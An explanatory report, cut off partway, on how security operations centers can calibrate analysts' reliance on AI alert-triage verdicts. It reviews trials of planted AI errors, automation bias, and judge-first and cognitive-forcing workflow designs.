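# Workflow designs for calibrated reliance on AI in security operations

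## What is calibrated reliance, and where does AI enter a security team's work?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It handles alerts, which are notices from detection tools or reports from users that something may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and SOCs now leave part of the sorting to AI systems that investigate an alert and judge whether it is malicious or benign. Calibrated reliance means following the AI's verdict when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Four workflow designs aim to bring a team closer to that standard, each by changing a different step in how the SOC handles an alert.

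### The path of an alert

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert from the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. A detection rule fired because a Windows machine had contacted a public website that shows visitors their internet address. The site is harmless, but infostealers (malware that collects passwords and other data) use such sites to report where a victim is.

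Detection tools watch network traffic and individual machines. Their output goes into a security information and event management system (SIEM), where analysts can search logs and alerts together. The most junior analysts, known as tier 1, then triage the incoming alerts, according to *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* by Kersten, Beelen and colleagues. In triage, they make the first decision on each alert, either closing it as harmless or passing it on for investigation. Tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates. In the division of work set out in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), tier 3 does forensics and hunts for intruders. At the commercial security operations center that Kersten and colleagues observed, the five tier-1 analysts in the study were interns with about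 three months' experience.

To investigate an alert like the university's, an analyst looks up the outside address with reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, matches that machine's temporary network address to a device, and matches the device to an owner. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of the time on the judgment itself. In the university's case, nothing tied the machine to malware, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

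In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. The SOC there received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. At least 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% had any link to a successful attack. These figures come from one research network that is unusually open to the outside world, and a corporate SOC would see a different mix.

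Nobody can read that many alerts, so software filters and merges them first. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigation, describes a SOC that still has hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after filtering, each taking an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, and the supercomputing centre's whole SOC has only nine people.

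Such timings are imprecise. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, assumes that a low-severity alert takes ten minutes (two for triage, five for analysis and three for writing it up), but notes that there is no standard way to measure the effort. At the university, the three busiest users of the AI took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes to close a ticket, including interruptions.

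Attackers can be quicker than any of this. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, the intruder got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. and was downloading files onto it by 3:44.

### Three places for the AI

The AI can advise while an analyst decides. Google's triage agent shows the analyst a verdict, a confidence level and a written explanation after an investigation that takes 60 seconds on average, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. By default, the investigation starts five minutes after the alert comes in, so the verdict will often be ready before anyone opens the case. The university's system, which its builders call the Companion, also advised. It could search logs and draft a report but not close a ticket.

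In a second arrangement, the AI decides and an analyst approves. This typically applies to drastic steps. For example, the AI concludes that an attacker controls a laptop and proposes cutting it off from the network, but nothing happens until a person agrees. Roch (2024), in *Augmented Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, places "human approval" one level above decision support on a scale of autonomy. The levels above it are, in ascending order, human veto, automation that keeps people informed, and full automation. Vendors promise human approval more readily than they specify when it is required. Google says that analysts keep control of high-impact actions, but TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that the company's announcement gives neither detailed criteria for when containment needs human consent nor false-positive rates.

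Advice and approval can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Companion drafted the entire closing report, and analysts filed 35 of 108 drafts unchanged. The decision was formally theirs, but someone reading those tickets later could not easily tell whether the analyst had reached a judgment or approved the Companion's.

The AI can also close an alert on its own. Microsoft documents a triage agent that resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a threat. An auto-closed alert is one that the AI judged benign and closed without a person looking at it.

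A SOC can use different arrangements for different work. In an example from Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a confident "false positive" verdict from the AI closes the alert, a less confident one sends it to an analyst, and a "true positive" starts a response such as isolating the machine. The AI's own confidence therefore determines whether anyone sees an alert it judges harmless. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) instead propose setting autonomy by the task's complexity and risk, on five levels from manual to fully autonomous.

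### Following the AI and overriding it

Wherever an analyst sees the AI's verdict and makes the final call, one of four things happens.

| | Analyst follows the AI | Analyst overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Calibrated reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong verdict, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The alert about the Windows machine belongs in the bottom right cell. Its text linked to a page about an infostealer sample as background reading. The Companion reported that sample as though it were on the machine and called the alert malicious, but the analyst overrode that verdict.

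Filling in the table requires knowing the right answer, and in security work there may be nobody who does. The Companion and the analysts directly contradicted each other on seven of the 108 tickets. The researchers judged one of the seven a clear AI error and the other six matters of judgment. In four of those six, the firewall had already dropped hostile-looking traffic, and the Companion called it malicious while the analysts closed the ticket as benign. The right answer can also depend on a SOC's own rules. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells tier 1 to dismiss failed attacks, so a "malicious" verdict on a failed attempt can be accurate about the attacker and still be the wrong triage decision there.

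The idea behind the table comes from general research on how people use AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments from that field, 20 of them with novices as participants. They use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. (Finer measures than four cells exist, and they become important once a manager wants to compare analysts.)

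### A thousand alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. The base rate, the share of all alerts that are real attacks, is 1%. The AI flags 30 alerts as malicious, and 9 of them are real attacks. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it catches, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, is 9 out of 30, or 30%. It calls the other 970 alerts benign and is right about 969 of them.

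This AI wrongly flags only 21 of 990 harmless alerts, about 2%, but its precision is just 30% because even 2% of the harmless alerts outnumber the attacks. If only 0.01% of alerts were real, the rate Yang and colleagues measured, the same AI would catch 90 of the 100 real alerts in a million and flag some 21,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged alert in 240 would be genuine. Ndichu and colleagues credit the security researcher Axelsson with formalising this problem as the base-rate fallacy. Base rates vary widely between kinds of alert, though. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that about 12% of the user-reported emails sampled for a trial of Microsoft's phishing agent were malicious.

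An analyst who trusts the AI completely and accepts its verdict on all 1,000 alerts is right 978 times, but also accepts all 22 of the AI's errors, including the missed attack. The analyst scores well because the AI is usually right, and contributes nothing to that score. An AI that called every alert benign would be right even more often, 990 times in 1,000, but would catch no attacks.

Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is something a person observably does, case by case. Someone who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it, and in a SOC a long queue could easily force them to. A survey of how far analysts trust their tools is therefore weak evidence of whether they catch the tools' mistakes.

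One main cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person acts on the machine's wrong instruction. Applied to triage, letting an intrusion run because the AI did not flag it would be an error of omission, and disconnecting a healthy server because the AI called it compromised would be an error of commission. They also give an example from outside security and AI, in which 736 UK sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution because people believed figures from the Post Office's faulty accounting system over substantial evidence to the contrary.

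Low base rates probably make the bias harder to overcome in a SOC. In the example above, an analyst who accepts the AI's "benign" verdicts without checking them is right 969 times out of 970, and routine work doesn't reveal the one error.

### Why the two errors do not cost the same

A wrong "malicious" verdict wastes ten or twenty minutes of an analyst's time on a harmless alert. The harm can be much greater when the wrong verdict is "benign". *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review, which lets the attack proceed undetected. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Security tools raised alerts before attackers broke into the American retailer Target, but the SOC did not act on them. Bono built the unequal harm of the two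 errors into the phishing trial's pay scheme, which awarded four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

AI agents may not reflect this asymmetry. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising a language-model agent and found that the agents ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it.

The asymmetry has limits. Where a "malicious" verdict sets off an automatic response, a mistake can take a working machine offline, which does more harm than wasting a few minutes of an analyst's reading time. False alarms also do harm when there are too many to review. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them for lack of time, and real attacks can be among those ignored. A wrongly closed alert also doesn't always mean a missed attack, since later alerts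 may reveal it. The intruder who got in at 3:42 used the captured server to scan and probe other machines, which set off more than a thousand further alerts. A quieter intruder would have given the team fewer chances to notice the attack, and network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert data.

### Four designs and where they act

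In the judge-first design, the analyst records a verdict during triage before the screen shows the AI's. Before anyone closes or escalates an alert, disagreement routing sends it to another reviewer if the analyst's and AI's verdicts differ. In an audit sample, people re-examine a random selection of auto-closed alerts. Managers can also track the agreement rate, the share of an analyst's decisions that match the AI's verdict, which they calculate over weeks or months of finished work rather than for individual alerts.

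Three of these four designs need an analyst's verdict, so they work only for alerts that a person reviews. The table of reliance does not apply to alerts that the AI closes alone, because no analyst is involved. For those alerts, every miss by the AI becomes a miss by the SOC, and the audit sample is the only one of the four designs that can be used.

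## How far do security analysts follow a wrong AI verdict?

In Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, analysts who could see the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly called benign, while analysts who judged emails from the same pool without AI missed 17%. This trial is the most direct evidence available because it deliberately showed wrong verdicts to professional analysts and had a comparison group without AI. When the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed with it, but 48% of the comparison group also took those emails for attacks, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

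### How the trial planted wrong verdicts

Bono recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each email, the analyst could open a folder containing a screenshot, the message's source text, a list of its links, screenshots of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments. The analyst then chose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back.

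Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three arms. The 52 people in the Control arm got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the Aware arm saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written explanation. Their queue put the emails that the agent labeled malicious first. The 59 in the Blind arm had their queue sorted the same way, but they saw no verdicts or explanations and didn't know that an AI had sorted it.

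The agent had judged every email in the pool correctly (82 harmless and 11 malicious), so Bono planted mistakes for analysts to catch. To create a miss, Bono took an attack that the agent had caught, changed the verdict to non-malicious and attached an explanation that fitted a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono created ten misses this way and, by reversing the method, five false alarms. None of the explanations obviously contradicted the email it was attached to.

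Each analyst's queue held four attacks the agent had flagged, 19 harmless emails it had cleared, one planted miss and one planted false alarm. The agent's "malicious" verdicts were therefore right 80% of the time, and its "non-malicious" verdicts 95% of the time. Bono gave the Aware arm these figures so that analysts new to the agent would not start with very different beliefs about it. The results describe people who knew how often the AI was wrong, which analysts in a working SOC may not know.

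### Results by type of verdict

The table gives the share of analysts whose judgment matched the agent's verdict. The Control arm never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts reached the same judgment unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Aware arm | Control arm | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
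| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

The agent's "benign" verdicts reduced false alarms but also led analysts to miss real attacks. Analysts without AI mistook 35% of the ordinary harmless emails for attacks, compared with 14% in the Aware arm. But analysts in the Aware arm were also more likely to clear a real attack when the agent had called it benign. Without AI, 83% of analysts caught these attacks. If the agent's verdict never helped anyone catch an attack they would otherwise have missed, it led about a third of the analysts who would have caught these attacks unaided (29 in 83) to miss them.

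In the Aware column, analysts accepted 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts and 46% of the wrong "benign" ones. But nearly half of the Control arm found the harmless emails behind those "malicious" verdicts suspicious with no AI involved, so the Aware figures alone don't show that wrong "malicious" verdicts are the greater danger.

The trial does not establish that analysts resist wrong "malicious" verdicts, because it could easily have missed a substantial effect. Only five different emails served as planted false alarms, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of a false alarm, calculated from the published percentages and arm sizes, runs from −13 to +25 points. The interval for a planted miss runs from 12 to 46 points. Evidence from other fields gives some reason to expect that false alarms also have an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people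 have acted on incorrect advice from automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks.

Still, wrong "benign" verdicts may well be harder to catch. In one of the agent's sample explanations, a "malicious" verdict is based on a fake DocuSign notice whose link leads to an unrelated domain, which an analyst can check against the screenshot. The sample explanation for a "benign" verdict mostly lists things the agent looked for and did not find, so an analyst can refute it only by finding something the agent missed.

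### Did the analysts rubber-stamp?

Bono writes that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts. The claim does not cover benign verdicts, on which Bono reports that analysts were less diligent.

One piece of evidence for the claim is that analysts in the Aware arm spent 53% longer on each malicious email than those in the Control arm. The times must be 2.8 and 1.9 minutes, a difference of almost a minute, although the paper gives them in seconds. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the 50.5 the paper reports for the whole queue, and nobody could read 25 emails with their attachments in 50 seconds.

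That minute is weaker evidence of independent checking than it seems. Analysts in the Aware arm saw the flagged emails in the first five places of the queue, while still getting used to the task, whereas those in the Control arm saw their malicious emails in random positions. The Aware analysts may also have spent some of the time reading the agent's explanations. A comparison with the Blind arm, which had the same order but no explanations, could settle this. Bono planned to compare the Aware arm with both other arms for each type of verdict, but the paper reports those accuracy rates, and the times per email, only for Aware and Control.

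This omission also affects the main finding. In the Aware arm, the planted miss was always among the last 20 emails, after all five the agent had flagged. After working through several attacks and then a run of harmless emails, an analyst may relax even without a verdict on the screen. If the Blind arm also missed far more than 17% of these attacks, much of the 29-point gap would be due to the ordering. As published, the gap measures the combined effect of the agent's ordering, verdicts and explanations.

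Analysts in the Aware arm accepted 86% of the agent's correct "benign" verdicts and 46% of its wrong ones. For "malicious" verdicts, the figures were 88% and 54%. The analysts clearly did not follow the agent blindly. Many looked at the evidence and overrode the agent where it was wrong, but less often than they should have, most clearly when it said "benign".

The trial's pay scheme, which weighted attacks four to one, would have rewarded analysts for copying every AI verdict. Copying would have scored 35 out of 40, while the published rates imply an average of about 33 for the Aware arm and 29 for the Control arm. Bono then ranked analysts on speed as well as accuracy, and paid the top tenth $85 and most of the others who finished in good faith $35. Copying takes almost no time, so it would probably have put an analyst near the top.

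Whether it makes sense to accept a "benign" verdict depends on what a miss costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for this. An analyst should escalate an alert when the probability that it is malicious is at least

C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)),

where C stands for the cost of each error. In the trial, a miss cost four times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold was 1/5, or 20%. The Aware arm knew that 5% of the agent's "benign" verdicts were wrong. Unless something in the email itself looked suspicious, accepting the verdict was the better bet.

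The threshold drops to 5% once a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes an analyst 10 to 20 minutes, 19 of them take between three and six and a half hours, and a missed intrusion can easily cost more than that. Deference that was reasonable under the trial's scoring could therefore be a serious mistake in a SOC. (Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule on simulated analysts whose behaviour they assumed, so their results are not evidence of how real analysts respond to an AI.)

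### What the gains in speed and accuracy measure

The trial's headline results are much more favourable to the agent. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and their F1 score rose by 77%. F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high.

Both results assume the workflow Bono recommends, in which analysts see only the emails the agent flagged and the agent closes the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way. Analysts in the Aware arm judged all 25 emails, and Bono then combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. Bono estimates that 83% of the speed gain comes from skipping the emails the agent cleared and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. On the full queue, the Aware arm took 50.5 minutes and the Control arm 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

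The 77% figure is also based on the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes, as on the original 93 emails. Every email that reaches an analyst is then a real attack, so the analyst cannot raise a false alarm and precision is necessarily 100%. F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.93.

With an agent whose precision and recall are both 80%, F1 reaches 0.77. That improvement comes entirely from precision, which rises from 0.42 to 0.88. Recall is 0.70 with the agent and 0.79 without it, but the gap shrinks to four points after adjusting for analysts' experience and is not statistically significant. The speed gain also depends on the agent's accuracy and on how common attacks are, falling to 3.1 times if the agent is 80% accurate and a fifth of the emails are malicious.

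We can also estimate from the published rates that, for analysts who read the whole queue, the agent's advice more than halved false alarms but did not help them find more attacks. Out of five attacks in a queue, the average analyst caught about 4.1 in both arms. The Aware arm did slightly better on the four attacks that the agent flagged and worse on the one that it missed, and the two effects cancelled out. Out of 20 harmless emails, the average analyst wrongly called about seven malicious in the Control arm and about three in the Aware arm.

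### From the trial to a working SOC

Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the trial can estimate an average for the group but can't identify which analysts are prone to overreliance. It also can't show what happens after an analyst learns that the AI has missed an attack, because nobody got feedback on their answers during the task.

The planted misses were also unusual. The agent had recognised each attack, and the Control arm caught most of them, so the evidence in the emails was probably fairly obvious. Attacks that really fool an AI are likely to be subtler, and people may miss more of them with or without its advice. But Bono chose explanations that fitted the emails, whereas a real mistake can come with an explanation that reveals the error. For instance, the university Companion's mistaken infostealer report also stated that there was no matching activity on the machine. It is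 unclear which of these differences matters more.

A fifth of the emails in the trial were attacks, a larger share than a SOC would normally see. The trial did not vary that share, so it cannot test whether analysts accept wrong "benign" verdicts more readily when attacks are rarer.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and had an interest in the speed and accuracy results. Bono leads with figures that assume a faultless agent, which makes the product look better. But Bono also reported that analysts missed more attacks after a wrong verdict, an unfavorable finding for the product, at least for a SOC that wants people to check the agent's work.

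### Studies that cannot show overreliance

An experiment can measure overreliance only if the AI is sometimes wrong and the researchers record what people do when it is. Several security studies with encouraging results do not meet this condition.

The best-known study is the benchmark in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people in SOC and incident response roles to investigate two alerts, either by hand or with an AI product from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage, and the other a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The group with AI finished one alert 45% faster and the other 61% faster. Dropzone AI gives the times as 58 minutes with AI against 105 without, and 30 against 78.

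According to the report, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study concerned alerts where people "validate a malicious finding". Neither that article nor the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) mentions any case where the AI gave wrong advice. The study is evidence that analysts work faster with AI help on real attacks, but it does not show whether they would notice an AI mistake.

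Published accounts also differ on how much accuracy improved. Every account that gives scores puts the group with AI at 97% on the first alert and 85% on the second. Virtualization Review reports 86% and 81% for the manual group, but Dropzone AI reports 68% and 63%. The Alliance's release reports gains of 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second, the same differences as in Dropzone's figures but in reverse order. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

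Someone who accepts a wrong verdict can be just as confident as someone who has checked a correct one. The two groups' similar confidence in their findings (3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale) therefore doesn't rule out overreliance, although Virtualization Review cites it as evidence that the results reflect real efficiency.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when the screen showed only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% with confidence plus an optional rationale.

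Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the study had no group working without AI. The 82% could therefore mean that people caught the AI's mistakes, or that they followed an AI that was right about that often. The study measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust in automation rather than by recording how much people relied on the AI.

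Novices in the study sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, and people got through these explanations fastest. This observation is relevant to SOCs because the agents from Microsoft and Google provide short written explanations.

### Studies in which the AI did make mistakes

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) asked 18 Google security analysts to work with summaries of 50 past incidents written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Analysts compared an AI summary with the original human one 211 times and found factual errors in the AI's version in 89 of those comparisons (42%). Some errors would matter in a real case. For example, one summary implied that security tools had blocked malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run.

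In another part of the study, analysts edited 75 AI drafts into finished summaries. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 44 (59%) of the drafts, and the median edit changed 27% of the text, so they were clearly reading the drafts before passing them on. Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the original human-written ones and preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons.

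The study did not count the errors that survived editing. The final comparison asked which summary was better overall, and a well-written summary can be preferred even if it contains a mistake. The conditions also favoured careful checking. Twelve of the 18 analysts had more than ten years' experience, and a form asked them after each AI draft how much factual correction it had needed, which would remind them to look for errors. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may miss some. Correcting a summary of a finished investigation also differs from deciding whether an alert is an attack, because the facts needed to correct the summary are already in the ticket.

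Less experienced people seem to check AI advice less. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) gives preliminary results from an experiment in which participants, about half of them new to secure design, judged which possible security threats to a system were real. The two groups with a language model correctly identified an average of 8.1 and 9.4 threats, against 6.0 and 7.4 in the groups without one. They also accepted more false threats, 7.4 and 4.7 against 3.5 and 3.1. Everyone with access to the model took its first advice.

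The extra errors here were false alarms, a type of error on which Bono found no clear effect. Only two of the people who got the model's advice had hands-on security experience, which may explain the difference, though the task was also very different from alert triage.

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which master's students with a language model did better than those without one at routine tasks such as spotting phishing. On harder tasks, such as matching defences to advanced attacks, students with the model sometimes followed its wrong suggestions. The article does not report how often this happened.

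Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, tested a task closer to SOC work. They built a simulated triage screen on which an AI recommended how to rank each alert, and included some alerts where its advice was misleading. Some participants accepted more of the recommendations as the session went on and spent less time on each. Others became suspicious after an early bad recommendation and kept overriding the AI even when it was right. Participants were also more likely to accept assertively worded advice than similar advice with hedges.

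These patterns are plausible, and the effect of early mistakes would matter to any SOC introducing an AI, but the paper gives little evidence for judging them. Malamas and Koutras do not state how many people took part or what share of the misleading recommendations participants accepted, and not all participants were professional analysts. They also compare people who met a misleading recommendation early with people who did not, yet they report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, the two groups can differ only in who noticed the mistake or how they reacted to it. People who notice mistakes may already be more sceptical, so the comparison can't show that an early error caused the later distrust.

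### Signs from live work

SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* cites a survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, in which 89% of respondents said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. The survey does not show how many wrong recommendations people caught before acting on them. In addition, 63% of respondents said they were spending more time reviewing and validating AI output.

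The university SOC's records show analysts' decisions on real tickets. Its analysts were willing to challenge the Companion, and one who asked where an internet address had come from found that the Companion had invented it. But they challenged it mostly to lower its verdicts. Figures from Banstola and colleagues imply that analysts lowered 8 of the Companion's 30 "malicious" verdicts and agreed with all 38 of its "benign" verdicts when they closed the tickets.

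This resembles the pattern in Microsoft's trial, but all 38 "benign" verdicts may have been correct, since most alerts at the university are harmless. The analysts had at least six months' experience there and chose which tickets to give the Companion, perhaps favouring ones they expected it to handle well. Banstola and colleagues had no one independently rework the tickets, so if the Companion and an analyst both missed an attack, the study would have counted it as agreement.

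## Does judging an alert before seeing the AI's verdict reduce overreliance?

Judging first seems to help people resist an AI's mistakes, but often only a little, and none of the supporting experiments took place in a SOC. Their participants were crowd workers looking at photographs of meals, lay people reading about crimes, and veterinary radiologists examining X-rays of dogs. Overall accuracy hardly changed where researchers measured it, probably because people who have committed to an answer also reject good advice.

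### The procedure and its variants

In a judge-first version of the university's case, where a Windows machine had contacted an address-lookup site, the analyst first sees the alert, the site's reputation, the machine's log entries and its owner's name, but not the AI's conclusion. The analyst chooses "malicious" or "benign", and the system locks that entry. The screen then shows the AI's verdict and explanation. The analyst keeps or replaces the first verdict and writes a one-line reason. The system stores both of the analyst's verdicts, so a manager can later see what the analyst thought unaided and whether that changed after seeing the AI's verdict.

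The AI can still do much of the work when analysts judge alerts first. The university's Companion, for example, could keep the lookups but withhold its draft report until the analyst has judged the alert. In the actual deployment, Banstola and colleagues told analysts to treat the output as decision support and not as an authoritative judgment. With that instruction, analysts can still see the AI's conclusion while they are deciding.

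The medical paper *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses "serial" for work in which physicians reach a diagnosis before they review the AI's suggestions, and "concurrent" for work in which they use the AI throughout.

Three variants also keep the verdict off the screen at first, but don't make the analyst commit:

- The AI's verdict appears only on request. An analyst who is sure can ignore it, and one who is in a hurry can ask for it at once.
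- The verdict appears after an enforced delay. The analyst has time to form a view but can also spend it on something else.
- The verdict never appears, as in the Blind arm of the Microsoft trial. The analyst can't over-rely on a verdict that stays hidden, but can't learn anything from it either.

### Why the order might matter

One proposed mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. An analyst who reads "benign" before opening the logs may look for reasons to agree. Hiding the verdict until the analyst has judged the alert removes that starting point.

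Judging an alert first may also reduce overreliance by making analysts put more effort into examining the evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely weigh each AI explanation on its merits, and instead decide whether to follow the AI from a general impression of its competence. Doctors interrupt this kind of quick judgment with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. An analyst who must commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's has to look at the evidence first, and can then check the AI's verdict against their own. This could be especially useful for "benign" verdicts, whose explanations mostly list things the AI did not find.

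Hiding the AI's verdict until the analyst has judged the alert is enough if overreliance comes from anchoring, but if it comes from lack of effort, an analyst who clicks "benign" without reading anything gains nothing from having clicked first.

Removing the verdict label from the screen may not hide the AI's verdict, because an AI-written summary can also reveal it. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people read descriptions of four products, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated each product after every step. The source they read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could shift an opinion anchored by a summary, but summaries could not shift one anchored by reviews. People rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

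Opinions about a dog leash have no right answer, so the experiment does not measure overreliance. But summarizing an alert also involves choosing what to put first and what to leave out. If the summary starts by mentioning an infostealer and omits that the firewall blocked the traffic, the analyst has in effect already read a verdict. Raw log entries and lookup results are safer, although the AI's choice of which ones to display can still be a hint.

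The order of the queue can also reveal the verdict. In the trial by Bono, the agent put the emails it classified as malicious at the top, so anyone who knew that rule could infer the verdict from an email's position. In a SOC where the AI closes alerts that it confidently classifies as benign, analysts can infer that any alert they receive is one the AI did not confidently classify as benign.

### The experiment with meals

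Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice with an online experiment on 199 people. Each question showed a photograph of a meal and asked participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the questions and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

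Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note on its confidence. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, or waited 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI. The table gives the results for the first choice, which was finding the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
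|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The benefit was less clear for the complete task, which included choosing a substitute. Correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 3% to 9%, but the drop in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, could be due to chance.

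These figures combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore can't show whether judging first works better than a 30-second wait, or how much judging first reduces overreliance by itself.

Forcing designs made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because the benefit of resisting bad advice was mostly offset by people also rejecting good advice. Given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the published averages imply that when the AI was right, people using a forcing design were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately.

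Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's share of correct answers on the complete task rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the first choice alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Any difference between the groups may therefore depend on how hard the task is.

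Another reported drawback is that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.7 with forcing and 3.9 without, and their wish to use the system at 3.6 and 3.8. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. The better evidence is that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

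### Radiologists and criminal cases

In earlier experiments with lay people, Green and Chen found marginal gains in overall performance when participants made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, but a later study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no difference. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) then tested professionals on a task close to their daily work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the assessment, and could then revise their diagnosis. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so the correct answer was usually "absent", just as most security alerts are harmless.

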